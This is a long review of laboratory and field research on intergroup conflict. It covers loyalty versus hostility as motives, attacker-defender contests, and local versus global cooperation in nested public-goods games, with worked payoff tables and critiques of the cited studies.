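When groups meet only once, they can't gain anything later by holding back, so talk should just help members fight together. Goren and Bornstein cite several one-round experiments in which it did, including some with the IPD. They also discuss the psychologists Insko and Schopler, who found that groups treat each other more competitively than individuals do in the same situation. Insko and Schopler proposed two explanations that both depend on members being able to talk. Members expect the other group to exploit them, and they encourage one another to exploit it.

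Contest experiments show a similar pattern, even when the groups meet repeatedly. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, studied contests in which the effort of a group's least active member determined the group's strength. Talking within their groups helped members coordinate on higher effort but lowered their earnings. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, also found that groups spent more when members could talk only within their own group.

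Part of the reason may be that a group loses more by offering peace in a contest. In the earlier IPD example, a group at war that holds back alone for one round loses 10 points a member, and a single round of peace then gains each member 20. In the contest used in Nottingham, two groups of four might each spend a total of 642 points a round, or about 160 a member. If one group spends nothing for a round, each member saves about 160 points but gives up an even chance of winning 1,000, for an expected loss of about 340. If the rivals respond and both groups cut their spending to almost nothing, each member gains only about 160 points a round, so the group needs more than two rounds of peace to recover its loss.

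Peace is also harder to define in a contest, where members can spend any amount. A reduction that they regard as generous may look to their rivals like weakness or chance. In Goren and Bornstein's IPD, by contrast, everyone could see whether a group of three had any contributors. The IPD-MD game makes the choice easier in one respect, because members who want to help their group can agree to use the harmless pool instead of giving nothing.

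Talk between groups removes some of this uncertainty. A group can say that a cut is deliberate, how long it will last and what level it wants the other side to match. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang found that talk between groups made the competition less destructive and raised earnings, the reverse of what happened when members talked only to their own side. Both sides still need some reason to keep an agreement, such as the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

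Punishment could give members another reason to keep the peace if groups used it against those who broke it. Members of the Nottingham groups couldn't talk, so they had no chance to agree on this, and their clearest standard for judging a teammate was what the others had spent. In the single groups that Alsobay and colleagues studied, communication was the best predictor of whether punishment left the group better off. The same might hold for groups in conflict if they talked to each other as well as among themselves. If members could talk only to their own side, they might just as easily agree to punish anyone who refused to fight.

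## Loyalty to one's own side or hostility to the other

People may fight for their group because they care about their teammates or because they want to hurt the other side. The motive matters for keeping the cooperation while ending the conflict, because people who fight out of loyalty would probably switch to a harmless way of helping their group if they had one, but those who fight out of hostility would not.

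### A harmless way to help

In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed the IPD-MD game to separate loyalty to one's own group from hostility to the other. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), players can help their group only by giving to a pool that also harms the rivals. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that players gave this pool about 30 percent of their money. The IPD-MD adds a pool that helps the group without harming the rivals. When players had both pools, they gave more in total but put only about 6 percent into the harmful one, about four fifths less.

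Talking within the group increased contributions to the harmless pool. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, talking had increased harm to the other group, but players there could help one another only by causing that harm.

Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) found much the same over repeated rounds. To create a history of conflict, they offered only the harmful pool at first, but players still preferred the harmless one when it became available. Across the two experiments, players with both pools gave 35 to 55 percent of their money in total, and only 4 to 6 percent went to the harmful pool.

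Other economic games also rarely produce aggression towards outsiders. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* reports that presenting an attack as a way to steal for one's own group did not increase aggression. But in most of these experiments, the experimenters had just divided strangers into groups, so the players had little reason to hate anyone.

### Rival fans and opposing parties

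Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, two pairs of old local rivals. Each fan joined two others from the same club and faced three fans of their own club, an ordinary opponent or their arch-rival. Each could keep €40 or give it to a pool that paid €20 to every member of their group, including the giver, so giving cost €20. A second, harmful pool made the same payments but also took €20 from each opponent. In a new version of the game, a helpful pool replaced the harmful one and paid €20 to every member of both groups, at no extra cost to the giver.

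The table shows the percentage of fans who made each choice.

| | Kept the money | Helped own group only | Helped own group, harmed the other | Helped both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 42 | – | 58 | – |
| IPD-MD | 21 | 56 | 23 | – |
| Version with a helpful pool | 12 | 35 | – | 53 |

With a harmless pool available, most people again avoided the harmful one, but 23 percent is far more than in the experiments with strangers. Fans used the harmful pool about as often against fans of their own club as against their arch-rivals, so hatred of the other club doesn't seem to be the reason. Perhaps they wanted their trio to finish ahead of whoever it was playing.

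Rivalry did affect whether fans helped their opponents. In the version with a helpful pool, 60 percent of fans who faced their arch-rivals paid to help only their teammates, although helping the opponents too would have cost nothing extra.

A second study used 1,550 students who supported one of four mainstream German parties. Some faced supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party they saw as morally opposed to their own. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from Weisel and Böhm's statistical model. The last column combines the games that had a harmful pool with those that had a helpful one.

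| Opponents | Contributed in the IPD | Contributed when they had a second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the same party | 26 | 71 |
| Supporters of its usual coalition partner | 28 | 69 |
| Supporters of a mainstream party on the other side | 35 | 66 |
| Supporters of the NPD | 50 | 62 |

Students were about twice as likely to contribute in the IPD when it meant harming NPD supporters rather than people who shared their politics. So hostility, or at least a lack of concern, does add to the conflict. But when students facing NPD supporters could choose a harmless pool, only about half of those who contributed chose the harmful one. When there was a helpful pool, 85 percent of contributors refused to help NPD supporters, even at no extra cost to themselves.

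So people are much readier to withhold help than to do harm, even when the consequences are similar. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, had the same people make both kinds of choice. Those who harmed the other group also tended to refuse to help it. But people who first had a chance to help the other group were reluctant to harm it, so the order of the choices may matter.

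Other studies of real groups found stronger hostility. Gershon and Fridman found that people would rather accept equal or greater harm to their own group than support an opposing one, as Bownds (2022) reports in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*. Loyalty can't explain that choice. Lehr (2017), in *When outgroup negativity trumps ingroup positivity*, found that fans of two rival baseball teams, the Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees, valued the other team's losses more than their own team's gains.

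### Spending beyond the group's interest

Parochial altruism is the willingness to make a personal sacrifice to help one's own group against another. Researchers often use the term for a combination of loyalty and hostility. De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015) observed parochial altruism in an IPD-MD experiment with 95 people, mainly among those whose self-control the experimenters had weakened beforehand (*In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*).

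Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) argue in *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts* that the same combination drives group contests. They had 128 students in Barcelona first play a two-person prisoner's dilemma. About 47 percent would never cooperate, 48 percent would cooperate if their partner did, and 3 percent would always cooperate. The students then spent 20 rounds competing in groups of four for a prize of 2,000 points, which the winners split equally.

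If members were selfish, each group would spend 125 points, and if groups maximised their own income, each would spend 500. A group that cared only about the gap between its income and its rivals' would spend 1,000. Winning brings such a group 2,000 points and denies the rivals the same amount, so it acts as if the prize were worth 4,000.

Without peer punishment, spending began near the 1,000-point level and fell to about 500. With punishment, it averaged more than 1,000 points per group and fell towards 1,000 only near the end. Students who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma spent more on the contest, although the difference was statistically significant only without punishment. As in Nottingham, the biggest spenders mostly punished those who had spent less.

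Abbink and colleagues argue that the big spenders were motivated partly by loyalty to their own group, but also wanted to hurt the other one. These students punished teammates for spending too little when the group was already spending more than was good for it, which loyalty alone would not explain. But they had cooperated with a partner earlier, so the researchers reason that they were not simply hostile people.

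The first step is sound, but the second assumes that students knew their group was overspending. Someone who resents a teammate for not doing her share may never have worked out the best level of spending. Fehr and Gächter found that people punish free-riders in much the same way when there is no rival to hurt. Students may also have enjoyed winning without caring what happened to the losers.

In October 2025, Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta published a more direct test, *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*. They removed the people whom a player could help or hurt but kept the contest almost unchanged. The 180 participants, in groups of three, played one contest and then 20 more. Each player had 60 units a round to keep or spend, and each member of the winning group received another 60.

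In one version, all six players were present. In another, the three teammates were present, but a computer replayed a rival group's choices from an earlier session. In the last version, the computer replayed the teammates' choices too, so each participant stood in for one member of an earlier group. The earlier players had already received their money, so the new contests could not affect them.

If loyalty increases spending, people should spend more with live teammates than with replayed ones. If hostility increases it, they should spend more against live rivals than against replayed ones. The table shows the average results for each version.

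| | Units spent per player, first contest | Units spent per player, next 20 contests | Choices of 5 units or fewer, next 20 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live teammates, live rivals | 20.9 | 15.3 | 22% |
| Live teammates, replayed rivals | 20.3 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Replayed teammates, replayed rivals | 20.8 | 15.2 | 33% |

Selfish players would spend 15 units per group, or 5 each if they split this equally. People spent about three times as much, even when nobody else could gain or lose anything from their choices. Replacing live rivals with replayed ones lowered average spending by about half a unit, well within the margin of error. Chowdhury and colleagues also told half of the participants that the groups reflected their taste in paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but this had no clear effect on average spending.

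This result weakens the evidence for hostility in Barcelona. High spending alone doesn't show that anyone wants to hurt the other side, since people could also spend a lot because they enjoy winning or misjudge how much to spend.

Choices of 5 units or fewer were most common when no other live players took part, a difference the averages do not show. After allowing for what happened in earlier rounds, Chowdhury and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only between the first and last versions, so they could not tell whether live teammates or live rivals had discouraged these choices.

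Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that live teammates make people more concerned about their own earnings when no live rivals distract them, but the evidence is weak. Low spending was more common when the teammates were also absent. Players who bore a larger share of their group's spending were less satisfied with the group, perhaps because they felt exploited, but on average this link was about equally strong with and without live rivals.

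Loyalty and hostility may still matter outside the laboratory. The groups in the experiment had no shared history, and if their members felt little sense of belonging, removing it would change little. Chowdhury and colleagues also doubt that replaying past choices fully removes social motives. A player may still want to beat a recorded opponent, much as a runner may want to beat someone else's old time.

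### Measuring the two motives separately

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a way to measure each motive separately. The method is meant to correct a flaw in earlier measures, which usually compared how much of their own money people gave to insiders and outsiders. A selfish person gives nothing to either, and so looks impartial even if she strongly prefers her own side.

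The new method uses two sets of six choices. The first set measures a person's altruism by having her divide money between herself and a member of her own group. The second measures parochialism, or how far she favours her own group, by having her divide money between a member of her group and a member of another. She receives nothing herself in the second set, so selfishness can't affect her choices.

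Böhm and colleagues describe a person's preferences as

*x* + *α* × *i* + *γ* × *o*

where *x* is her own money, *i* is what a member of her group receives and *o* is what an outsider receives. The weight *α* shows how much she values a group member's money compared with her own, and *γ* does the same for an outsider's. If the weights are equal, she is impartial. If *γ* is smaller than *α* but still positive, she favours her own side but would rather see an outsider gain than not. Only a negative *γ* means that she wants outsiders to lose.

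The five studies had 1,121 participants, some of whom the researchers measured more than once. In 43 percent of all measurements, people were generous and impartial. In 14 percent they were generous with a mild preference for their own side, in 29 percent they were selfish with the same mild preference, and in 8 percent they were selfish and impartial. All other types together made up about 6 percent, including people with a strong bias against outsiders. These samples don't represent any whole population, but they included groups in serious conflict.

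Both motives helped predict how people behaved. Among 193 fans of the rival clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, the more altruistic fans gave more in the IPD, and so did the more parochial ones. In an IPD-MD game with 425 American Democrats and Republicans, altruistic people who favoured their own party gave most to the harmful pool, while more impartial altruistic people gave most to the harmless one.

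However, the statistical models explained only 21 percent of the variation in gifts to the harmless pool and 4 percent in gifts to the harmful one. Factors other than these two measures evidently account for much of what leads a person to harm the other side. For example, someone who expects an attack may attack first, but Böhm and colleagues didn't measure what participants expected others to do.

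In most of the samples, more altruistic people were also fairer to outsiders, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Generosity within a group therefore doesn't have to come with hostility towards other groups.

Two of the studies examined how conflict relates to these motives. The Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia, regularly fight neighbouring groups, and people often die in the fighting. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 Nyangatom who lived near hostile groups with 50 who lived several days' walk away. Over half of those who lived near hostile groups had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent of the others.

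The people near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom, by 0.4 standard deviations, but no more biased against the enemy group. Across both areas, 100 of the 111 participants had only the milder form of bias, so even in a deadly conflict most people favoured their own side without showing a clear wish to hurt the other.

In the other study, 236 Americans rated how much conflict they saw between five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or men and women. They then made choices about the pair with the most conflict and the pair with the least. They favoured their own side slightly more (by 0.14 standard deviations) where they saw more conflict, but were no more generous to its members.

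People were not randomly assigned to these conflicts, so the conflicts may not have caused the differences. For example, more generous people might be more willing to stay near a dangerous border. But the results suggest that people are hostile to particular opponents rather than to outsiders in general.

### How conflict lasts without much hatred

In the IPD-MD game, players can avoid harming the other group at no cost to their own, because both pools pay their own group the same amount. Outside the laboratory, the harmless option may be worse for their own group.

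*Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* reports two experiments, with 132 and 210 participants. Group members could contribute to pools that differed in how much they returned, how equally they shared the returns and whether they harmed another group. Some people chose a harmful pool over a harmless one when the harmless pool paid their group less or divided the money unequally. They accepted the harm as a by-product of making their own group richer or fairer.

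Suppose that, in the earlier IPD-MD example, a token in the harmful pool earns each member of the giver's group 1.2 points instead of 1, and still takes 1 point from each rival. There are again two groups of three, and each member has ten tokens worth 2 points each. The table shows what each member earns if everyone gives all ten tokens, with the row group's earnings first.

| | Rivals use the harmless pool | Rivals use the harmful pool |
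|---|---|---|
| **Own group uses the harmless pool** | 30, 30 | 0, 36 |
| **Own group uses the harmful pool** | 36, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each group does better with the harmful pool, whatever the other does, but if both use it, everyone earns 6 points instead of 30. Nobody in this example wants the rivals to lose. When a member moves one token to the harmful pool, her group gains 0.6 points in total and the rivals lose 3. She will therefore move it unless she values a rival's point at more than a fifth of a teammate's, so indifference to the rivals is enough to start the conflict, but mild favouritism towards her own group is not.

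Retaliation can then keep the conflict going. After each round of the by-product experiments, participants saw how much they had lost because of the other group, and those who had been harmed tended to retaliate. Victims can't tell whether their rivals acted out of spite or were just trying to help one another, and the loss is the same either way. Groups may also be less willing to switch to a harmless alternative after several rounds of revenge than to choose one that was available from the start, although players in the repeated IPD-MD game did switch.

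People who want to be good teammates can prolong a conflict in other ways. In *Partner Selection and Reputation Signaling Escalate Coalitionary Conflict*, participants expected that favouring their own side in public would make others more likely to choose them as allies. *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* reports three experiments with 602 people in which members of a group under attack could stay and fight or leave. The less it cost to leave, the more of them left, but some stayed to fight because they cared about their teammates.

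## Attackers and defenders

In the games described earlier, both groups usually have the same reasons to fight, but many real conflicts are one-sided. For example, one country wants its neighbour's land, and the neighbour only wants to keep it. The attacker-defender contest models this by giving only one group something to win.

### One round of the contest

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues designed a version for groups in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (2016). Three attackers face three defenders, and each player has 20 tokens. They all decide at the same time how many tokens to give to their side's effort, and these tokens are lost whoever wins. If the attackers give more in total than the defenders, they take everything the defenders kept and split it equally. Otherwise, the players on both sides keep what they didn't give.

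Suppose each attacker gives 8 tokens and each defender gives 6. The attackers win by 24 tokens to 18 and split the 42 tokens the defenders kept. Each attacker gets 14 of these on top of the 12 she kept, and finishes with 26. The defenders finish with nothing. If the defenders had given 8 each, the sides would have tied and all six players would have finished with 12.

The players as a whole do best if nobody gives anything, but the attackers then have a reason to give. The table shows what each player earns if all members of a side give the same amount, either nothing or 6 tokens each. Each defender's earnings come first, then each attacker's.

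| | Attackers give nothing | Attackers give 6 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders give nothing** | 20, 20 | 0, 34 |
| **Defenders give 6 each** | 14, 20 | 14, 14 |

If nobody is spending, attackers can raise their earnings from 20 to 34 by attacking. The defenders then do better by defending, because they keep 14 tokens instead of losing everything. But an attack on a prepared defence only wastes tokens, so the attackers stop. Once they have stopped, the defenders can save 6 tokens each by no longer defending, which gives the attackers a reason to attack again.

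Defenders therefore gain by matching the attackers' choice, while attackers gain by striking when the defence is weak and holding back when it is strong. With any pair of fixed choices, one side would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random. In this example, the attackers attack 30 percent of the time, the defenders defend 70 percent of the time, and three attacks in ten succeed.

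*Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) describes the equilibrium when one attacker faces one defender and both can spend any amount of their resources. Neither spends more than about 63 percent. The attacker spends nothing about 37 percent of the time and seldom makes a weak attack, while the defender nearly always spends something. Each also has a reason to mislead the other, because attackers benefit from seeming peaceful and defenders from seeming strong.

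De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, point out that this contest combines two familiar games. The attackers compete out of greed, as in the game of chicken, and the defenders compete out of fear, as in the assurance game.

### How groups played

De Dreu and colleagues ran the contest with 276 people recruited on a university campus in Amsterdam. Each of the 46 sessions included two contests of five rounds. One contest followed the basic rules. In the other, players could punish their teammates (in the first experiment) or choose one after another (in the second).

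Under the basic rules, defenders gave an average of about 10.6 of their 20 tokens and attackers about 7.8. Attackers won 22.5 percent of the rounds. Across all conditions, De Dreu and colleagues reported a defender survival rate of roughly 70 percent.

Part of this advantage comes from the rules, which let defenders survive a tie. Even in equilibrium, attackers would win only 32 percent of rounds. The paper reports that attackers spent less than the theory predicts, but it appears to compare what each member gave with a prediction for the whole group. The equilibrium strategies it lists predict an average of about 3.4 tokens for each attacker and 3.3 for each defender, so both sides spent more than twice as much as predicted. This fits the later experiments that De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues review, in which attackers and defenders both overspent.

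Attackers also coordinated less well. Their contributions varied more within a group, and 23 to 31 percent of them gave nothing under the basic rules, whereas few defenders did. The payoffs help to explain this, since an attacker who gives nothing keeps her 20 tokens whatever happens and still shares in any victory, while a defender who does the same loses all 20 if the defence fails.

The two experiments tested whether attackers lose because they are unwilling to contribute or because they coordinate badly. Peer punishment reduced the share of attackers who gave nothing from 23 to 13 percent, but it didn't help them win more often. When attackers instead chose in turn and could see what their teammates had already given, their success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent. A first player who gives a lot shows the others that an attack is worth joining, and one who gives nothing lets them save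 their tokens for another round.

De Dreu and colleagues conclude that coordination is the attackers' main problem. The second experiment supports this, but the first does less to rule out a lack of motivation, because punishment raised the attackers' contributions by an amount that only just reached statistical significance. That increase may have been too small to overcome defenders who were giving over a third more.

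Being attacked also seemed to bring defenders together. In 24 of the sessions, De Dreu and Gross asked players after ten rounds how strongly they identified with their group. Defenders identified with their group more than attackers did, and more strongly when their rivals had spent more on attacking them. Defenders who identified more strongly had also contributed more. Attackers who identified more strongly had contributed less, perhaps because people distanced themselves from groups that kept spending and losing. Since players answered only at the end, their identification may have been as much a result of contributing as a cause of it.

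### Hunts, takeovers and disputes between states

De Dreu and colleagues compared these results with records of real attacks. They collected studies of wolves, lions, killer whales and other mammals that hunt in groups, keeping only those in which the prey mainly fought back instead of fleeing. They also used three datasets on hostile takeovers, in which a company keeps trying to buy another after its offer has been rejected, and a database of 2,586 militarised disputes between states since 1816. About two thirds of the disputes they could classify were between a state that wanted to change the status quo and one that wanted to preserve it.

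| | Cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Group hunts | 1,382 | 33% |
| Hostile takeovers | 1,637 | 40% |
| Disputes between an attacking and a defending state | 1,556 | 18–32% |
| The contest under the basic rules | 230 rounds | 22.5% |

The range for states depends on 260 disputes with an unclear outcome. Leaving them out gives a success rate of 18 percent, and counting them all as successes gives 32 percent. The paper gives an upper figure of 38 percent because it adds these cases to the successes but not to the total. Attackers seldom got what they wanted, but they were also seldom beaten. Of the 1,057 failures, 985 were stalemates and only 72 were victories for the defender.

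Attacks often fail in very different settings, but the records can't show that they fail for the same reason. A moose facing wolves has no teammates to organise, and company directors don't decide on a takeover by each secretly spending their own money. Success rates also vary within a category. In the newspaper industry, 53 percent of hostile takeovers succeeded, compared with 35 percent in the two other sets of data.

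The game itself also doesn't imply a success rate of about a third. If attacking and defending each cost 10 tokens in the earlier table instead of 6, half of all attacks would succeed in equilibrium. The laboratory rate also counts rounds in which the attackers spent nothing, while a record of hunts or takeovers includes only actual attempts.

Selection may also explain part of the pattern. In a commentary published with the 2019 paper, Hafer argues that whoever holds a prize has usually won it in an earlier contest, while a challenger has often lost one. Defenders would then tend to value the prize more or fight better than attackers, even if attack and defence were equally easy to organise.

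### Power, luck and surprise

Other commentaries questioned how well the game represents real conflicts. Andrews, Huddy and colleagues objected that the game gives attackers and defenders equal resources, whereas most political conflicts involve unequal power. De Dreu and Gross had already acknowledged that inequality could change the motivation to attack or defend, and De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues later explained how it could do so.

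In equilibrium, conflict is least intense when the attackers have less than half of the defenders' resources, and most intense when they have about two thirds. The attackers' chance of success rises steeply until they reach about two thirds, then hardly changes even if they become far richer, because they spend a smaller share of what they have.

Attackers in this game can take only what the defenders haven't spent, so the more the defenders spend on defence, the less there is to win. Land or a market doesn't shrink in this way when its owner defends it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the game that superior resources don't help in war.

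The economist Subhasish Chowdhury points out that the side that spends more always wins this contest, while in many conflicts spending only improves the odds. Suppose one attacker and one defender have 20 tokens each and spend *a* and *d*, and the attacker wins with a probability of *a*/(*a* + *d*). On average, the attacker earns

20 − *a* + (20 − *d*) × *a*/(*a* + *d*)

and the defender earns

(20 − *d*) × *d*/(*a* + *d*)

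If the attacker spends about 3.4 tokens and the defender about 5.5, neither can do better by changing only her own spending. Luck therefore replaces the endless cycle with an equilibrium in fixed choices, in which the attacker wins 38 percent of the time.

The defender spends more in this equilibrium even though both players are selfish and treat gains and losses alike. De Dreu and Gross attribute heavier spending on defence largely to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Chowdhury cites an experiment with a lottery that supports this explanation, but in a contest like the one above, some of the difference in spending would appear even without loss aversion.

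Buckner and Glowacki argue that the game leaves out surprise, the attackers' main advantage. Raiders in small-scale societies choose the time and place, and retreat if they meet resistance. In data from 44 societies in lowland South America, an attacker died in only 5 of 238 fatal incidents. The data omit raids in which nobody died and include killings within groups, so they don't give a success rate for raids, but they show that attackers who choose their moment can face little risk of dying.

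If the attackers could see the defence before choosing, and each group acted as a unit, they would attack whenever the defenders had given fewer than 30 tokens in total. Against a defence of 29, for example, they could spend 30 to capture 31. Defenders would have to give 30, half of everything they had, to make an attack unprofitable. This would keep them safe, but they would lose those tokens in every round, including rounds in which nobody had planned to attack.

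Hüffmeier and Mazei challenge the claim that groups are harder to mobilise for attack than for defence. They describe experiments with a prisoner's dilemma that had a third option, withdrawal, which protected a group from exploitation but didn't let it exploit the other side. In games played once, groups chose to compete at least as often as they withdrew. But each group's members decided jointly, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether individuals would contribute to an attack if each decided alone.

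Attackers may also become more willing to fight when their own position is insecure. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, players in some conditions risked losing tokens they hadn't contributed. When attackers faced this risk, their average contribution rose from 7.8 to 11.0 tokens. Some of the increase makes economic sense, since attackers give up less by spending a token they might lose anyway. But the amount they spent above the equilibrium also rose, from 2.4 to 3.8 tokens, while defenders' overspending barely changed.

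This fits De Dreu and Gross's suggestion that outsiders can reduce attacks by making the status quo better for the potential attacker. They warn that strengthening the defender could backfire, because a richer defender is a more tempting target.

### When defenders can leave

Nobody in the basic contest can escape. Buckner and Glowacki note that people caught in an ambush often run, and Lopez adds that those who run can regroup and retaliate. Defenders in the 2016 experiments would often have done better by leaving. In the first experiment, they finished rounds that had no punishment with an average of 7.6 of their 20 tokens, so a defender who expected this would have gained by paying up to 12 tokens to leave.

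Snijder and colleagues (2024), discussed in the previous section, found that some defenders stay because they care about their teammates. *Fight or flight*, a conference abstract, describes experiments on what defenders lose, economically and socially, by leaving. Three defenders with 20 tokens each could pay to leave before the fighting started. Anyone who left was safe, while the remaining defenders faced all three attackers.

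In the first experiment, 132 people said in a survey whether they would stay at each possible price of leaving, and another 240 played the game in groups for 40 rounds while that price changed. Defenders stayed more often when leaving cost more and when they had defended themselves successfully before. But some stayed even when leaving was clearly more profitable.

A second experiment, also with 240 people, varied which defenders could leave. Those who could were most likely to stay when their teammates could not. Leaving would make the remaining group weaker and easier to rob, so staying is a sacrifice that helps the others. It also keeps the contest going, with both sides spending more tokens and the attackers having more to take if they win.

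### Striking first

A defender who expects an attack may strike first. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, studied this with 176 people. Two players at computers could each attack the other at any moment. An attack cost the attacker a little and the victim more, so a player might attack out of spite or out of fear that the other would attack first.

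Fear increased attacks, but spite did not. People were also no more likely to attack a member of the other group than one of their own. The experimenters had only just created these groups, so the result may not hold for groups with a history of violence. Still, it shows that pre-emptive attacks can occur without hostility towards outsiders, as long as each player can hurt the other and neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Even then, attacking was not the most common choice, as Mifune and Simunovic note in their commentary on the 2019 paper.

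### When both sides think they are defending

In the attacker-defender experiments, the rules determined which group was the attacker, because only one group could take anything from the other. Rusch and Böhm argue that the roles in real conflicts are seldom so clear. Most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Long conflicts consist of raids and counter-raids in which the roles keep changing, and a side may even strike first because it expects to be attacked.

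A group also has reason to claim the defender's role, because doing so rallies its members and makes it look less threatening to outsiders. Andrews and colleagues give the example of the Iraq War, which the American government presented beforehand as protection against terrorism and nuclear weapons. People with little power may sincerely regard a challenge to the status quo as self-defence, because the status quo harms them.

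Halevy cites research on the nuclear arms race of the 1980s which found that decision-makers sometimes believed their own side was playing assurance and the other side was playing chicken. This belief makes peace harder to reach even if both sides are really playing assurance, because a side has a reason not to promise to hold back if it expects its rival to exploit the promise.

In the earlier table, a defender who leaves herself unprotected keeps 20 tokens if no attack comes and loses everything if one does, while a defender who gives 6 tokens is sure to keep 14. So she should defend whenever she thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 percent. Now suppose both groups are defenders and neither wants anything the other has. If each puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent, every member will give up 6 tokens a round to guard against an attack that nobody is planning. If those tokens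 buy weapons that could also be used to attack, each group will see the other arming and may conclude that the chance of an attack is higher than 40 percent.

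## Contributing to the local group or to everyone

Former rivals often have something to gain from working together. Parties that have just fought an election may need to form a coalition, and employees of two competing firms may end up in the same company after a merger. Beekman, Cheung and Levely (2014), in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups*, describe a failure to cooperate in Bosnia, where Muslims and Christians had separate schools and even separate fire departments two decades after the wars in the Balkans.

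A separate fire department doesn't harm the other side, but a joint one could probably protect everyone for less money. Researchers study this choice with the nested dilemma, in which each player can keep her money, give it to her own group (parochial cooperation) or give it to a larger group that includes everyone (universal cooperation).

### One token with three uses

Beekman and colleagues used two groups of three players and gave each player 100 tokens. The experimenter multiplied each group's local pool by 1.5 and shared it among that group's three members. Both groups could also contribute to a global pool, which the experimenter either doubled or tripled and shared among all six players. The table shows what one token returns.

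| What the player does with the token | Herself | Her group, including her | The other group | All six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives it to the local pool | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gives it to the global pool, which doubles | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gives it to the global pool, which triples | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A selfish player keeps everything, because any contribution costs her at least half a token. The global return matters to a player who cares about her group. When the global pool doubles contributions, a token there earns her group one token, the same as if she had kept it and half a token less than in the local pool. When the global pool triples contributions, her group gets 1.5 tokens from either pool, so she can help the other group at no cost to her own.

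The next table shows what each player earns if the global pool doubles and every member of a group gives all her tokens to the same pool. The row group's earnings come first.

| | Other group uses its local pool | Other group uses the global pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Own group uses its local pool** | 150, 150 | 250, 100 |
| **Own group uses the global pool** | 100, 250 | 200, 200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the groups. Each group earns 50 tokens more per member by using its local pool, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both use the global pool. If the global pool triples contributions, the dilemma disappears for groups that care only about their own income. Each player then earns 300 when both groups give globally and 150 when both give locally, and neither group can gain by being the only one to switch pools. A group that wants to finish ahead still prefers its local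 pool, because its contributions to the global pool benefit the other group as much as its own.

The weights that Böhm and colleagues used, *α* for a teammate's money and *γ* for an outsider's, show how much goodwill each choice requires. A token in the local pool is worth 0.5 × (1 + 2*α*) to a player, which is more than the 1 she gives up if *α* is above 0.5. A token in the tripled global pool is worth

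0.5 × (1 + 2*α* + 3*γ*)

She prefers this to the local pool if *γ* is above zero, so any goodwill towards outsiders is enough. But if the pool only doubles, a player who values a teammate's token at 0.7 would have to value an outsider's at more than 0.4.

### What draws people to the global pool

How much people give to each group depends partly on how they see the groups. In *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, Wit and Kerr (2002) emphasised one of three ways of seeing the same people: as six individuals, as two subgroups or as one collective. Participants cared more about whichever level the experimenters emphasised, and gave more to it. They gave least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups.

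This reversed, and giving to the collective rose, when participants came to see the members of either subgroup as individuals. Giving also rose when a second division cut across the first, so that some people in opposing subgroups shared a category.

The returns from each pool also affect how much people give, though the early evidence is limited. Blackwell and McKee (2003), in *Only for my own neighborhood?*, formed groups at random and identified them by colour. Fellner and Lünser (2008), in *Cooperation in Local and Global Groups*, report that people in this experiment gave to a more productive global pool without giving less to their local one, but note that it had only one independent observation per condition. Blackwell and McKee (2010), in *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, later ran experiments in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and participants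 from all three countries gave more to the small group.

Fellner and Lünser had 128 students in Bonn play 20 rounds in local groups of four, with two local groups making up each global group of eight. Each student had 20 points a round. Students could see what each member of their local group had given to the local pool, and the computer highlighted the largest gift. For the global pool, they saw only the total and the average.

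| | Both pools equally productive | Global pool more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a point in the local pool, to the giver and to everyone | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.4, 1.6 |
| Return on a point in the global pool, to the giver and to everyone | 0.2, 1.6 | 0.3, 2.4 |
| Points given to the local pool | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Points given to the global pool | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Points kept | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 86% | 64% |

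When the pools were equally productive, students gave nearly eight times as much to the local one. When the global pool was more productive, they gave mostly to it at first, even though a point given there returned less to them and to their own group. But global giving then fell by more than half a point a round, while local giving held steady. In the second half of the experiment, the local pool received slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. The more productive global pool raised students' maximum possible earnings by 50 percent, but their actual earnings rose by only 12 percent.

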